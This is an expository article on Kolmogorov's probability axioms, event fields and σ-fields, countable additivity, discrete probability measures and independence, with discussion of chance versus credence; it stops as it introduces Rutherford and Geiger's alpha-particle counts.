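# Kolmogorov's Axioms, Discrete Probability Measures and the Question of Physical Probability

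## Outcomes, events and two meanings of probability

Probability theory is the branch of mathematics that treats chance and uncertainty with numbers between 0 and 1. It grew out of the letters that Pierre de Fermat and Blaise Pascal exchanged about games of chance in seventeenth-century France, and it had no agreed foundation for more than two centuries. At the start of the twentieth century, the German mathematician David Hilbert put it on his list of open problems. He classed probability with mechanics as a physical science and asked for axioms like those geometry already had (Psillos and Stergiou 2024, *Probability and Induction*).

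The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out six short axioms for probability in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability* (1933, English translation 1950). He drew on measure theory, in which Henri Lebesgue had extended the notions of length, area and volume to very irregular sets, and which Maurice Fréchet had then made independent of geometry. In Kolmogorov's system, a probability is the size of an event, on a scale where an event that must happen has size 1, and the axioms govern how these sizes combine. They are now the usual starting point in mathematics, statistics and physics, but people who accept them still disagree about what the numbers measure. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sorts their opinions into formalist (probability is only notation inside an axiom system), subjectivist (it is an observer's degree of belief) and objectivist (it is a fact about the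 world or about logic).

### A coin tossed twice

Kolmogorov starts from a set of conditions that someone can repeat any number of times. His example is two tosses of a coin, which have four possible outcomes: HH, HT, TH and TT, where H is heads and T is tails. An outcome is one complete way the experiment can turn out; Kolmogorov calls it an "elementary event". The list must include every outcome that the experimenter regards as possible beforehand, even if some never occur. Drawing it up therefore involves some choice. Kolmogorov's list leaves out the coin landing on its edge. Someone who cares only about the number of heads could use the outcomes 0, 1 and 2, but then couldn't express "heads on the first toss".

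An event is a set of outcomes, and it happens when the actual outcome belongs to the set. The event "a repetition" (both tosses show the same face) is the set {HH, TT}. Four outcomes can form sixteen sets, counting the empty set and the set of all four, so this experiment has sixteen events. If the tosses give HH, the eight events that contain HH all happen together.

This definition is useful because "and", "or" and "not" become operations on sets. Let R be the repetition, {HH, TT}, and let F be "heads on the first toss", {HH, HT}.

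| Sets | Events | With two tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Union of A and B | A or B happens, or both | R or F: {HH, HT, TT} |
| Intersection of A and B | A and B both happen | R and F: {HH} |
| Complement of A | A does not happen | not R: {HT, TH} |
| B is a subset of A | whenever B happens, A happens | {HH} lies inside R |
| A and B have no common member | A and B exclude each other | {HH} and {TT} |
| The empty set | an impossible event | heads and tails on the same toss |
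| The set of all outcomes | an event that must happen | {HH, HT, TH, TT} |

Outcomes and events need not come from repeatable experiments. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), David Lewis uses possible worlds as outcomes, where a possible world is a complete way things might have gone. A proposition is then the set of worlds in which it is true, so "the suspect is guilty" is an event even though nobody can repeat the crime.

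### Which sets of outcomes are events

Kolmogorov requires only that the event space, the collection of events that receive probabilities, be a field, so not every set of outcomes has to be an event. A field contains the set of all outcomes, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any two of its members. It therefore also contains the intersection of any two members, because "A and B" is the complement of "not A, or not B". Joining two events in a field with "and" or "or", or negating either one, always gives another event in the field.

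If a die lands behind a screen and an assistant calls out only "odd" or "even", there are six outcomes, which form sixty-four sets, but the event space that fits the calls has only four members: the empty set, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and the set of all six numbers. These four sets form a field because their complements and unions are also among them. The sets {1} and "less than 4" are not in the field, so they have no probability in this model, which is different from having probability zero. A fair die and a trick die that lands only on 1 or 2, each half of the time, produce "odd" equally often, so a listener could not determine the probability of {1} from the calls alone.

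If the assistant also reports whether the number is below 4, the event space needs more events. Together, the two reports divide the outcomes into the cells {1, 3}, {5}, {2} and {4, 6}, and the unions of these cells make sixteen events. "The die shows 5" now has a probability, but "the die shows 1" still doesn't.

Infinite sets of outcomes call for a stricter notion than a field. If someone tosses a coin forever, the events that are certain to be decided within some fixed number of tosses form a field. For example, if three tosses decide A and ten decide B, then ten decide "A or B". The event "the first head comes on an even-numbered toss" is the union of "first head on toss 2", "first head on toss 4" and so on. Each of these events belongs to the field, but their union does not, because any fixed number of tosses could all be tails, which would not determine whether the event occurs. A σ-field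 (read "sigma-field") is a field that also contains the union of every infinite sequence of its members. With finitely many outcomes, every field is a σ-field because it contains only finitely many sets.

Kolmogorov held that mathematicians have full freedom of action only in a σ-field, which he called a "Borel field", because there they run no risk of meeting an event that lacks a probability. But he acknowledged that the sets one adds to extend a field of observable events to a σ-field are in general "merely ideal events to which nothing corresponds in the outside world".

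### Chance and credence

"Probability" can mean either chance or credence. A chance, or physical probability, is a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone believes, as in "This atom has a one-half chance of decaying within the hour." A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, as in "I am 50% sure that the suspect is guilty." Lewis considered himself a subjectivist about probability but insisted on keeping both concepts. In his view, the chance that a radioactive atom will decay in the coming year does not depend on what people think, and it would be the same if no other atom of the kind existed.

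Credence, unlike chance, depends on a person's evidence. A fingerprint on the window may raise an investigator's credence from 50% to 90% without changing anything about the night of the crime. Two investigators with different files may reasonably hold different credences, but if two physicists give different chances for the same atom at the same moment, at least one of them is wrong.

The two numbers can also differ for a single event. In Lewis's account, an event's chance depends on the time, and he illustrates this with a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. At the start the walker may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 the walker has strayed and the chance is down to 26%. At 11:45, after some luck, it is 78%. At 11:49 the walker arrives, and from then on the chance is 100%. A friend who waits outside and hears nothing can properly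 stay 42% confident throughout. The suspect's case is similar. By the time of the trial the crime lies in the past, so the chance that the suspect committed it is 1 or 0, though a juror's credence may lie anywhere in between.

Radioactive decay is a better example of chance than a coin toss. Lewis thought that coin tosses were chance processes because air resistance depends in part on chemical bonds that form and break by chance, but he told doubters to think of radioactive decay instead. He also pointed out that "a fair coin" is shorthand, since the 50% chance of heads belongs to the whole set-up of coin, tosser, air and landing surface.

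Other writers divide the concepts differently. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) adds a third, the support that a body of evidence gives to a claim, as when a geologist says that in light of the seismological data California will probably have a major earthquake this decade. This concerns what the data justify, whether or not anybody believes it, and is closer to credence than to chance. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, wants fewer concepts. He reserves the word "probability" for events that can recur under similar conditions and whose frequencies stabilize, and prefers to speak of the "likelihood" that a particular person will do something. On his usage, the sentence about the suspect states no probability. This dispute is largely about a word, since the investigator still has a degree of belief, and one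 can still ask whether degrees of belief follow the same rules as the chances of atoms.

For Lewis, chance and credence both belong to propositions, so both need an event space. He takes credence to cover every proposition, but he assumes only that the propositions with chances are closed under "and", "or" and "not", which makes them a field. He gives no argument for this assumption, and someone could deny it.

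### What the axioms leave open

Hilbert thought the basic elements of a theory could be anything, whereas people had long read the axioms of geometry as truths about points and lines, objects that everyone was supposed to know already. In a letter to the logician Gottlob Frege of 29 December 1899, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, he called a theory a scaffolding of concepts together with the necessary relations between them. He wrote that if the axioms hold for love, law and chimney-sweep in place of points, Pythagoras' theorem holds for them too.

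Kolmogorov adopted this view and referred his readers to Hilbert. He wrote that once the axioms are set, every proof must rest on them alone, whatever the elements represent. He added that any such theory has an unlimited number of interpretations. Some of them have nothing to do with probability. For example, each part of a loaf of bread has a share of the total mass. These shares satisfy the axioms, because none is negative, the whole loaf has share 1, and the share of two separate pieces together is the sum of their shares. Yet nobody thinks that mass is a kind of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, this is because mass does not play the right role in our thinking. Starting from propositions is not enough either. Assigning 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one also satisfies the axioms, but these numbers are no use for expressing uncertainty.

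The question "Are the axioms true?" therefore has no answer until someone says what the numbers stand for. A statement that does this is a bridge principle. Two examples are "The probability of an event is the share of trials in which it happens" and "The probability of a proposition is the degree to which Anna believes it." Kolmogorov gave the subject two pages and told readers with purely mathematical interests that they could skip them. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, finds two bridge principles in those pages, one for long series of trials and one for a single trial.

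Once a bridge principle connects probabilities to something outside the mathematics, such as a person's confidence, the axioms can fail to hold. Suppose Anna is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it will not. Because exactly one of these events must happen, the axioms require their probabilities to sum to 1, but hers sum to 1.2. According to the philosopher Aidan Lyon, the fault in such a case could lie in the axioms, the bridge principle, or the way someone applied them.

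The application is the easiest part to question. Perhaps Anna took the questions to be about "some rain" and "a mostly dry day", which can both come true, so the addition rule never applied to her answers. If she did understand them, one can change the bridge so that the numbers represent the beliefs of a perfectly rational person in Anna's position, or give up the addition rule for beliefs. Mathematicians and philosophers have developed formal theories without that rule, and others that drop different parts of Kolmogorov's system.

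Each of these repairs can be abused. If a defender of the axioms always blames the application, no evidence can count against the axioms. Appealing to a rational person is no better if "rational" just means "has beliefs that obey the axioms", because the axioms then hold by definition and Anna learns nothing about why she should change her mind. One can also make the axioms hold for chance by definition, by refusing to call any physical tendency a chance unless it obeys them. *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* requires more of a fully adequate theory, which must explain why chances are probabilities and account for their objectivity and their authority over what we believe and choose. According to the paper, no earlier theory does all of this.

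For each thing that people call a probability, we can therefore ask whether it obeys Kolmogorov's axioms and, if so, why. Shares of trials add up because counts do, at least when the number of trials is finite. Counting doesn't guarantee that Anna's beliefs add up, so we need an argument that she would be worse off, or less reasonable, if they didn't. For causal tendencies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, it is unclear on certain accounts whether some of the axioms hold.

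## The probability measure: Kolmogorov's six axioms

Kolmogorov introduces the events first and the numbers second. He writes E for the set of all outcomes, and gives each event A a number P(A), its probability, only once the event space is in place. *An event is a set, not a number* (2026), a paper on teaching probability, recommends the same order for schools. In the terms of the previous section, his axioms are:

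- I. The event space is a field.
- II. The event space contains E.
- III. Every event A has a probability P(A), which is a real number and not negative.
- IV. P(E) = 1.
- V. If A and B exclude each other, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- VI. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be events, each containing the next. If no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) tends to 0 as n grows.

Textbooks now usually give three axioms, which match the six as follows.

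| 1933 | Today |
|---|---|
| I and II | No axiom: the definition of the event space already makes it a σ-field |
| III | Non-negativity: P(A) is at least 0 |
| IV | Normalization: P(E) = 1 |
| V and VI | Countable additivity: if the events A₁, A₂, … all exclude one another, the probability of their union is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … |

Axiom II requires the field to contain the set of all outcomes. A field in the sense of the previous section always does, but Kolmogorov used the definition of the set theorist Felix Hausdorff, which requires only that the union, intersection and difference of any two members also be members. For example, the finite sets of whole numbers form a field in Hausdorff's sense, but the set of all whole numbers is not among them. Without Axiom II, the event that is certain to happen might not be assigned a probability.

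Some authors stay closer to Kolmogorov's 1933 formulation. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* lets physicists either add continuity as a fourth axiom or strengthen the addition rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey treats non-negativity and normalization as largely conventions, since one could equally well measure probability from 0 to 100. The existence of a maximum is not a convention, though, because lengths and volumes have none.

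### What follows from the first five axioms

An event A and its complement exclude each other and together make up E. So P(A) + P(not A) = P(E) by Axiom V, and P(E) is 1 by Axiom IV. This gives the complement rule:

P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

Anna's beliefs about rain broke this rule. Because P(not A) cannot be negative, P(A) cannot exceed 1, so Kolmogorov did not need an axiom for the upper limit. The empty set is the complement of E, so its probability is 1 − 1 = 0. An event with probability 0 need not be empty, however. Someone who lists "edge" among the ways a coin can land may give the event {edge} probability 0 without breaking any axiom.

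If B is a subset of A, then A splits into two mutually exclusive events, B and "A but not B". Axiom V gives P(A) = P(B) + P(A but not B). The last term is not negative, so P(B) is at most P(A), a property called monotonicity. For example, heavy rain cannot be more probable than rain.

When two events can happen together, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice. To correct for this, split "A or B" into A and "B but not A", so that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A). Then split B into "A and B" and "B but not A", so that P(B but not A) = P(B) − P(A and B). Substituting gives the inclusion-exclusion rule:

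P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With a fair die, "odd" and "less than 4" each have probability 1/2, and they overlap in {1, 3}, which has probability 2/6. The probability of "odd or less than 4" is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/6 = 4/6, which matches the four outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 5.

These rules derive some probabilities from others, but the axioms themselves fix only the probability of E, which is 1, and of the empty set, which is 0. For this reason Kolmogorov called his system incomplete. He also called it consistent, and proved this with an example that has a single outcome, so that its only events are E and the empty set. The example satisfies all the axioms, so they cannot contradict one another.

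The system is incomplete because different problems need different probability measures, and the axioms do not single one out. A fair die and a loaded die both satisfy them. The claim "some event has probability 1/2" is true of a fair coin and false of Kolmogorov's one-outcome example, so nobody can prove or refute it from the axioms. Kolmogorov did not regard this as a defect, and compared his definitions with those of groups in algebra, where a few axioms deliberately describe many different structures.

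### Continuity and countable additivity

Kolmogorov waited until his second chapter to introduce Axiom VI because it matters only when there are infinitely many events. In a finite event space, a decreasing sequence of events has only finitely many different members, so it eventually stays at the smallest one. If no outcome belongs to every member, the smallest is the empty set, which already has probability 0 under the first five axioms.

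Axiom VI adds a real restriction when there are infinitely many events. Suppose that the outcomes are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … and that Aₙ is the event "the number is at least n". Each of these events contains the next, and every number eventually drops out. For example, 17 belongs to A₁₇ but not to A₁₈. The axiom requires the probability of Aₙ to approach 0 as n grows, so no fixed positive amount of probability can remain in all of these events.

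Given the first five axioms, Axiom VI is equivalent to countable additivity. To derive countable additivity from it, let A₁, A₂, … be mutually exclusive events whose union A is also an event.

1. Let Rₙ be what remains of A after one takes away A₁, …, Aₙ. It is an event, because a field contains the difference of any two of its members.
2. Each Rₙ contains the next. No outcome belongs to all of them, because an outcome in A lies in some Aₖ and is therefore missing from Rₖ.
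3. By Axiom VI, P(Rₙ) tends to 0.
4. A consists of A₁, …, Aₙ and Rₙ, which exclude one another. Using Axiom V n times gives P(A) = P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(Rₙ).
5. As n grows, the last term vanishes, so the sums P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) approach P(A). This is countable additivity.

For the other direction, assume countable additivity and let A₁, A₂, … be a decreasing sequence of events with no outcome common to all.

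1. Let Dₙ be the set of outcomes that belong to Aₙ but not to Aₙ₊₁, that is, those that drop out at step n. These events exclude one another, because an outcome drops out only once.
2. Every outcome in Aₙ drops out at step n or later, so Aₙ is the union of Dₙ, Dₙ₊₁, Dₙ₊₂ and so on.
3. By countable additivity, P(A₁) = P(D₁) + P(D₂) + …. The terms of this infinite sum add up to a finite number, so what is left of the sum from the nth term onwards tends to 0.
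4. What is left from the nth term onwards is P(Dₙ) + P(Dₙ₊₁) + …, which equals P(Aₙ). So P(Aₙ) tends to 0, as Axiom VI requires.

Kolmogorov wrote out the derivation of countable additivity and referred readers to the Polish mathematician Otton Nikodym for the converse. Countable additivity also implies Axiom V. Applied to an infinite sequence of empty sets, it gives P(empty set) as an infinite sum of copies of itself, which is possible only if P(empty set) is 0. Applying it to two mutually exclusive events followed by infinitely many empty sets then gives the addition rule for two events. The single modern axiom of countable additivity can therefore replace two of Kolmogorov's.

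Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use a version of continuity for growing events. If each event lies inside the next and their union is A, their probabilities rise to P(A). For a number picked from the interval between 0 and 1, the probability that it is at least 1/n therefore tends to the probability that it is above 0 as n grows.

### An example in which only Axiom VI fails

Axiom VI does not follow from the other five, because they can all hold when it fails. Suppose the outcomes are again the whole numbers, and the events are the finite sets and the cofinite sets (those that leave out only finitely many numbers). Every finite set has probability 0 and every cofinite set has probability 1.

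These events form a field, because the complement of a finite set is cofinite and vice versa, the union of two finite sets is finite, and any union that includes a cofinite set is cofinite. The set of all whole numbers leaves out nothing, so it is cofinite and has probability 1. Axioms I to IV therefore hold.

Axiom V concerns two events with no number in common. They cannot both be cofinite, because two cofinite sets share all but finitely many numbers. If both are finite, so is their union, and 0 = 0 + 0. If one is finite and the other cofinite, their union is cofinite, and 1 = 0 + 1.

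Axiom VI fails on the sequence "at least 1", "at least 2", "at least 3" and so on. Each of these events leaves out only finitely many numbers, so each has probability 1, but no number belongs to all of them. Countable additivity also fails, because each single number has probability 0 but the set of all numbers has probability 1.

The choice of event space matters here. If every set of whole numbers were an event and only the full set had probability 1, the even numbers and the odd numbers would each have probability 0 while their union had probability 1, which breaks Axiom V. Restricting the events to finite and cofinite sets avoids this problem because neither the set of even numbers nor the set of odd numbers is finite or cofinite.

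Ugo Broggi claimed in his 1907 dissertation on the axioms of probability, written under Hilbert, that finite additivity implies countable additivity. Hugo Steinhaus pointed out the mistake in 1923, according to Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's history of Kolmogorov's 1933 book, *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006; *Grundbegriffe* means "basic concepts"). Kolmogorov offered no evidence from experience for Axiom VI and adopted it because it had proved useful. Whether there is a better reason is discussed in a later section.

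### From a field to a σ-field

Axioms I and II require only a field, whereas today's textbooks require a σ-field. Kolmogorov's extension theorem shows that if P satisfies all six axioms on a field, it has exactly one non-negative, countably additive extension to the smallest σ-field containing that field.

Kolmogorov defined the extended probability of a set A by considering every way to cover A with finitely or countably many events from the field. For each covering, he added up the probabilities of its events, and the probability of A is the largest number that no such total falls below. An event already in the field keeps its old probability, because it covers itself and the probabilities in any covering add up to at least the probability of the event. By Constantin Carathéodory's theory of measure, the new probabilities are countably additive on the σ-field.

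The standard example, in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Two Fundamental Probabilistic Models* (2018), is an infinite series of fair coin tosses in which every sequence of n results has probability 1/2ⁿ. This rule assigns probabilities only to events decided within some fixed number of tosses, which form a field. Axiom VI holds on this field because any decreasing sequence of non-empty events in it has an outcome in common. To find one, we can choose a first result that leaves every event in the sequence possible, then a second, and so on. The resulting series belongs to every event because finitely many tosses decide each one.

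The theorem therefore applies. The event "the first head comes on an even-numbered toss", which was not in the field, now has probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. "Heads for ever" requires the first n tosses to be heads, so its probability is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n and must be 0.

Kolmogorov called the sets that the extension adds "merely ideal events", but he held that they are safe to use in calculations. If a calculation that uses them gives the probability of an observable event, the result will not conflict with the event's original probability, because the extension does not change the original probabilities.

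It is not always possible to give every set of outcomes a probability. *Kolmogorov's axiomatization of probability*, a set of course notes from Caltech, describes an obstacle that Hausdorff found in 1914. If a certain countable set of points is removed from the surface of a sphere, the rest splits into three pieces, A, B and C, such that rotating the sphere can carry any one of the sets A, B, C and "B or C" exactly onto any other. If rotation does not change a set's probability, then A, B and C have probability 1/3 each and "B or C" has 2/3. But "B or C" is also a rotated copy of A, so it has probability 1/3. The contradiction uses only the addition of finitely many events, so dropping Axiom VI would not remove it. A probability on the sphere that treats all directions alike must therefore leave some sets out of the event space.

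### Independence

Two events are independent when the probability that both happen is the product of their probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Kolmogorov defined A and B as independent when P(A and B) = P(A)P(B), without using conditional probability. When P(A) is above zero, this is equivalent to saying that learning that A has happened leaves the probability of B unchanged. If A and B are independent, then so are A and "not B", because P(A and not B) = P(A) − P(A)P(B) = P(A) × (1 − P(B)) = P(A) × P(not B).

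For more than two events, Kolmogorov required the product rule for every selection of two or more of them. Three events need four equations, one for each pair and one for all three, and ten events need 1,013. He took an example from Sergei Bernstein to show why the pairs are not enough. There are four outcomes, each with probability 1/4, and two tosses of a fair coin will serve:

- A is "heads on the first toss", {HH, HT}.
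- B is "heads on the second toss", {HH, TH}.
- C is "a repetition", {HH, TT}.

The events "first toss heads", "second toss heads" and "the tosses match" each have probability 1/2. Any two of them share only the outcome HH, which has probability 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2, so every pair is independent. But all three together also have probability 1/4, not the 1/8 that the product rule requires, so they are not mutually independent. Knowing that the first toss was heads leaves the probability of a match at 1/2, but knowing that both tosses were heads raises it to 1.

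The equation for all three events is not enough by itself either. If C is impossible, both sides are 0 for any A and B, even if A and B are the same event.

Kolmogorov thought that independence set probability apart from the rest of measure theory. He acknowledged that, mathematically, probability theory is a special application of the theory of measures, which he called additive set functions. He therefore asked how it had grown into a large science with its own methods. The requirements that probabilities be non-negative and that P(E) equal 1 could not explain this, since neither raises any new difficulty. He pointed instead to the subject's history, in which Laplace, Poisson, Chebyshev, Markov and others had built it by studying long series of independent trials. Later authors who dropped full independence still had to assume a weaker condition to get significant results. In a Markov chain,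 for instance, the probabilities for the next result depend on past results only through the latest one.

Independence greatly reduces how many probabilities one has to specify. Ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences, and in general one has to choose 1,023 numbers to fix all their probabilities. If the tosses are independent, ten numbers are enough: the probability of heads on each toss.

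The product rule can also hold for measures that have nothing to do with probability. The top half and left half of a uniform loaf of bread, for example, overlap in a quarter of the loaf, so they are "independent" too. Kolmogorov's claim is that questions about independence made probability theory worth developing, and the history he cites is good evidence for that. But this doesn't settle when events in the world are independent, which he considered one of the most important problems in the philosophy of the natural sciences and beyond the scope of his book.

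### Where the axioms came from

For two centuries before 1933, mathematicians defined the probability of an event as the number of equally likely cases in its favour divided by the total number of cases. Under that definition, Axiom V is a theorem about counting. Shafer and Vovk trace the idea of making it an axiom to Georg Bohlmann's lectures on the mathematics of life insurance, which Hilbert cited when he posed his problem.

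Countable additivity came from Émile Borel. In the 1890s he measured complicated sets of numbers by covering them with countably many intervals, and in 1909 he brought the idea into probability. He argued that in an endless series of fair coin tosses, the share of heads tends to 1/2 with probability 1, a result now called the strong law of large numbers. His proof had gaps that others filled. He was uneasy about assuming countable additivity in general, because he saw nothing absurd in infinitely many zeros adding up to more than zero.

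Henri Lebesgue built his theory of integration on Borel's way of measuring sets, and Johann Radon extended it to other measures on ordinary space. In 1915 Maurice Fréchet noticed that much of Radon's reasoning worked for any set. But Fréchet thought of probability as an application of mathematics, so he did not think he was giving it axioms.

Richard von Mises defined probability as the relative frequency that an event approaches in an infinite, irregular sequence of trials. Kolmogorov left such sequences out of his axioms but credited von Mises when discussing how probability applies to experiments.

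Kolmogorov had sketched most of the system in a paper that he wrote in 1927 and published in 1929, which treated probability as one case of a general theory of measure. In this he followed Evgeny Slutsky, who in 1922 had proposed replacing the word "probability" in the mathematics with "valence". By the time Kolmogorov wrote the book, in the winter of 1932–33 (Shafer and Vovk 2003, *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*), he had dropped Slutsky's caution and called the numbers in the abstract theory probabilities.

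Shafer and Vovk consider this choice of name one of the book's main achievements. Kolmogorov singled out his treatment of conditional probability and of probabilities on infinite-dimensional spaces as going beyond what specialists knew. But the mathematics behind conditional probability was Nikodym's, and Percy Daniell had proved a theorem very close to Kolmogorov's on infinite-dimensional spaces in 1919.

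Fréchet said in 1937 that Kolmogorov's achievement was to bring the pieces together and take responsibility for saying that nothing further was needed. Shafer and Vovk agree that he brought the pieces together, but think more was needed. Kolmogorov's book gave an account of conditional probability that did not suit the growing theory of Markov processes, and its construction for infinite-dimensional spaces left out events that people wanted to discuss, such as "the path of this drifting particle has no jumps". Mathematicians took some decades to develop general methods that include such events.

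## Discrete measures: probabilities built from weights on single outcomes

The six axioms set conditions on a probability measure without supplying one. When the outcomes form a finite or countable set, and every set of outcomes is an event, every measure that meets these conditions can be built by giving each outcome a weight and adding up the weights of the outcomes in each event. A set is countable if someone could list its members as a first, a second, a third and so on, even if the list never ends. The whole numbers and the fractions are both countable.

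### Adding up weights

Kolmogorov begins with finitely many outcomes a₁, …, aₖ. He assigns them any non-negative weights p₁, …, pₖ that add up to 1 and defines P(A) as the sum of the weights of the outcomes in A. For a loaded die with weight 0.5 on the six and 0.1 on each other face, P(even) = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7.

Axioms I and II hold because every set of outcomes is an event. Axiom III holds because a sum of non-negative numbers is not negative, and Axiom IV holds because the weights add up to 1. If A and B exclude each other, each outcome in "A or B" belongs to exactly one of them, so its weight is counted in exactly one of the two sums, and Axiom V follows. Axiom VI holds automatically when there are only finitely many events.

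In his second chapter Kolmogorov extends the construction to an infinite list of outcomes a₁, a₂, a₃, …, whose weights satisfy p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = 1. P(A) may then be an infinite sum, and the value of some infinite sums depends on the order of their terms. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … sums to about 0.693, but the same terms arranged with two negative terms after each positive one (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …) sum to half that. If sums of weights could change in this way, P(A) would depend on the order in which the outcomes are listed.

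A series with no negative terms has the same total in any order, a well-known fact that *Sums and integration against counting measure* (2023) applies to sums over any countable set. To prove it, let T be the total in the original order. Any finitely many terms of the reordered series occur among the first N terms of the original for large enough N, so their sum is at most T. The reordered total is therefore at most T. Swapping the two orders in this argument shows that T is at most the reordered total, so the totals are equal. We can thus think of P(A) as the smallest number that no finite sum of weights from A exceeds, which doesn't depend on order.

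Countable additivity needs slightly more justification, because it groups the terms into infinitely many sums. Let A be the union of mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, ….

1. Take any finitely many outcomes from A. They all lie in A₁, …, Aₖ for some k, so their weights come to at most P(A₁) + … + P(Aₖ). No finite selection from A therefore exceeds the infinite sum P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …, and so P(A) does not exceed it either.
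2. Conversely, pick any k and any small number ε. From each of A₁, …, Aₖ choose finitely many outcomes whose weights come within ε/k of that event's probability.
3. The chosen outcomes all lie in A, and none appears twice. So P(A) is at least P(A₁) + … + P(Aₖ) − ε.
4. Since ε can be as small as we like, P(A) is at least P(A₁) + … + P(Aₖ). Since this holds for every k, P(A) is at least the infinite sum, and the two are equal.

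Countable additivity gives Axioms V and VI, so the recipe satisfies all six. We can also check Axiom VI directly. Some finite set of outcomes has more than 99% of the weight. If a sequence of events shrinks so that each outcome eventually drops out, the whole finite set is gone after finitely many steps, and less than 1% of the weight remains. The same argument works for any other percentage below 100, so the probabilities tend to zero.

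### Why there are no other measures

Kolmogorov states without proof that this recipe yields every probability measure on all subsets of a countable set. To prove it, let P be any such measure, and let pₙ be the probability of {aₙ}, the event containing only the outcome aₙ. By Axiom III, no pₙ is negative. The events {a₁}, {a₂}, … are mutually exclusive and their union is the set E of all outcomes, so by countable additivity p₁ + p₂ + … = P(E) = 1. Likewise, any event A is the union of the single-outcome events it contains, so P(A) is the sum of their weights.

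Weights and measures therefore correspond one to one, as Döbler (2025) notes in *Discrete probability spaces revisited* before turning to smaller event spaces. Two people who assign the same probability to each single outcome must also assign the same probability to every event.

The proof fails without countable additivity. In the previous section's example with finite and cofinite sets, each number had probability 0 and the whole set had probability 1, which no weights can produce. Weights also can't give every whole number the same probability, since equal positive weights add up to infinity and zeros add up to 0.

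### Two dice and the first head

Rolling a red die and a blue die gives one of 36 pairs of faces, and if the dice are fair, each pair has weight 1/36. The sum of the faces also has a discrete measure, in which the weight of each sum is the total weight of the pairs that produce it.

| Sum | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, in 36ths | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

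The probability of a sum of 10 or more is 3/36 + 2/36 + 1/36 = 1/6, and the probability of an even sum is 18/36 = 1/2.

The axioms give no reason to prefer these weights to others. Someone could give each of the eleven sums weight 1/11. Someone who ignored the colours would count 21 combinations, because red 3 with blue 4 and red 4 with blue 3 would be one combination. Equal weights would then give a 7 the probability 3/21 = 1/7 instead of 1/6. Both assignments satisfy every axiom. The argument against them depends on how dice behave. Two separate dice can land 3 and 4 in two ways, and they roll the same way whether or not an observer can tell them apart.

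The set of outcomes can be infinite, as when we toss a fair coin until the first head and count the tosses. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first n of them add up to 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the total is 1, and the probability of needing more than ten tosses is 1/1,024. The coin could in principle never land heads, and we can add "never" as an outcome, but only with weight 0, because the other weights already add up to 1.

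An even number of tosses has probability 1/3, as in the previous section. This also follows from the weights, because each even number has half the weight of the odd number before it. The even numbers therefore have half the total weight of the odd ones, 1/3 against 2/3. If two people take turns tossing and the first head wins, whoever starts wins with probability 2/3. The advantage is smaller if they roll a die and the first six wins. Each weight is then 5/6 of the one before, so the second player wins with probability 5/11.

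Adding weights is enough for this calculation, without the extension theorem, because the waiting time takes only countably many values even though there are uncountably many infinite sequences of tosses. Döbler uses this example to show that discrete measures often describe quantities that arise from a much larger set of outcomes.

### Multiplying weights for independent trials

The weight 1/36 is 1/6 × 1/6, and the same multiplication gives a measure for any finite series of independent trials. Each trial has its own list of results, with weights that add up to 1. An outcome of the series is a list with one result from each trial, and its weight is the product of their weights. If a bent coin lands heads with weight 0.6, then three tosses have these weights:

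| Outcomes | Weight of each | Together |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| HHT, HTH, THH | 0.144 | 0.432 |
| HTT, THT, TTH | 0.096 | 0.288 |
| TTT | 0.064 | 0.064 |

These products always add up to 1. If we group the lists that agree on every trial except the last, the weights in each group are one fixed product multiplied by each weight of the last trial in turn. The last trial's weights add up to 1, so the group's total weight equals the fixed product. We can therefore drop the last trial, then the one before it, until only the first trial is left, and its weights add up to 1.

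The same cancellation shows that the trials are independent. To get the probability of heads on the first toss and tails on the third, we sum over both results of the second toss. Its weights add up to 1, which leaves 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The same happens whichever trials we fix, so the probability is always the product of the fixed weights, as independence requires.

Without independence, the weights of the separate trials do not determine the weights of the series. If a mechanism makes the blue die always match the red one, each die taken alone still has weight 1/6 on every face, but the six matching pairs have weight 1/6 each, and a sum of 7 has probability 0. For two dice, independence reduces the number of freely chosen weights from 35 to 10, five for each die.

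### Counting alpha particles

Some radioactive atoms emit alpha particles, and in 1910 physicists did not know whether these emissions were random. One emission might, for example, have triggered others in neighbouring atoms. To find out, Rutherford, Geiger and Bateman (1910), in *The probability variations in the distribution of α particles*, compared observed counts with a set of weights.

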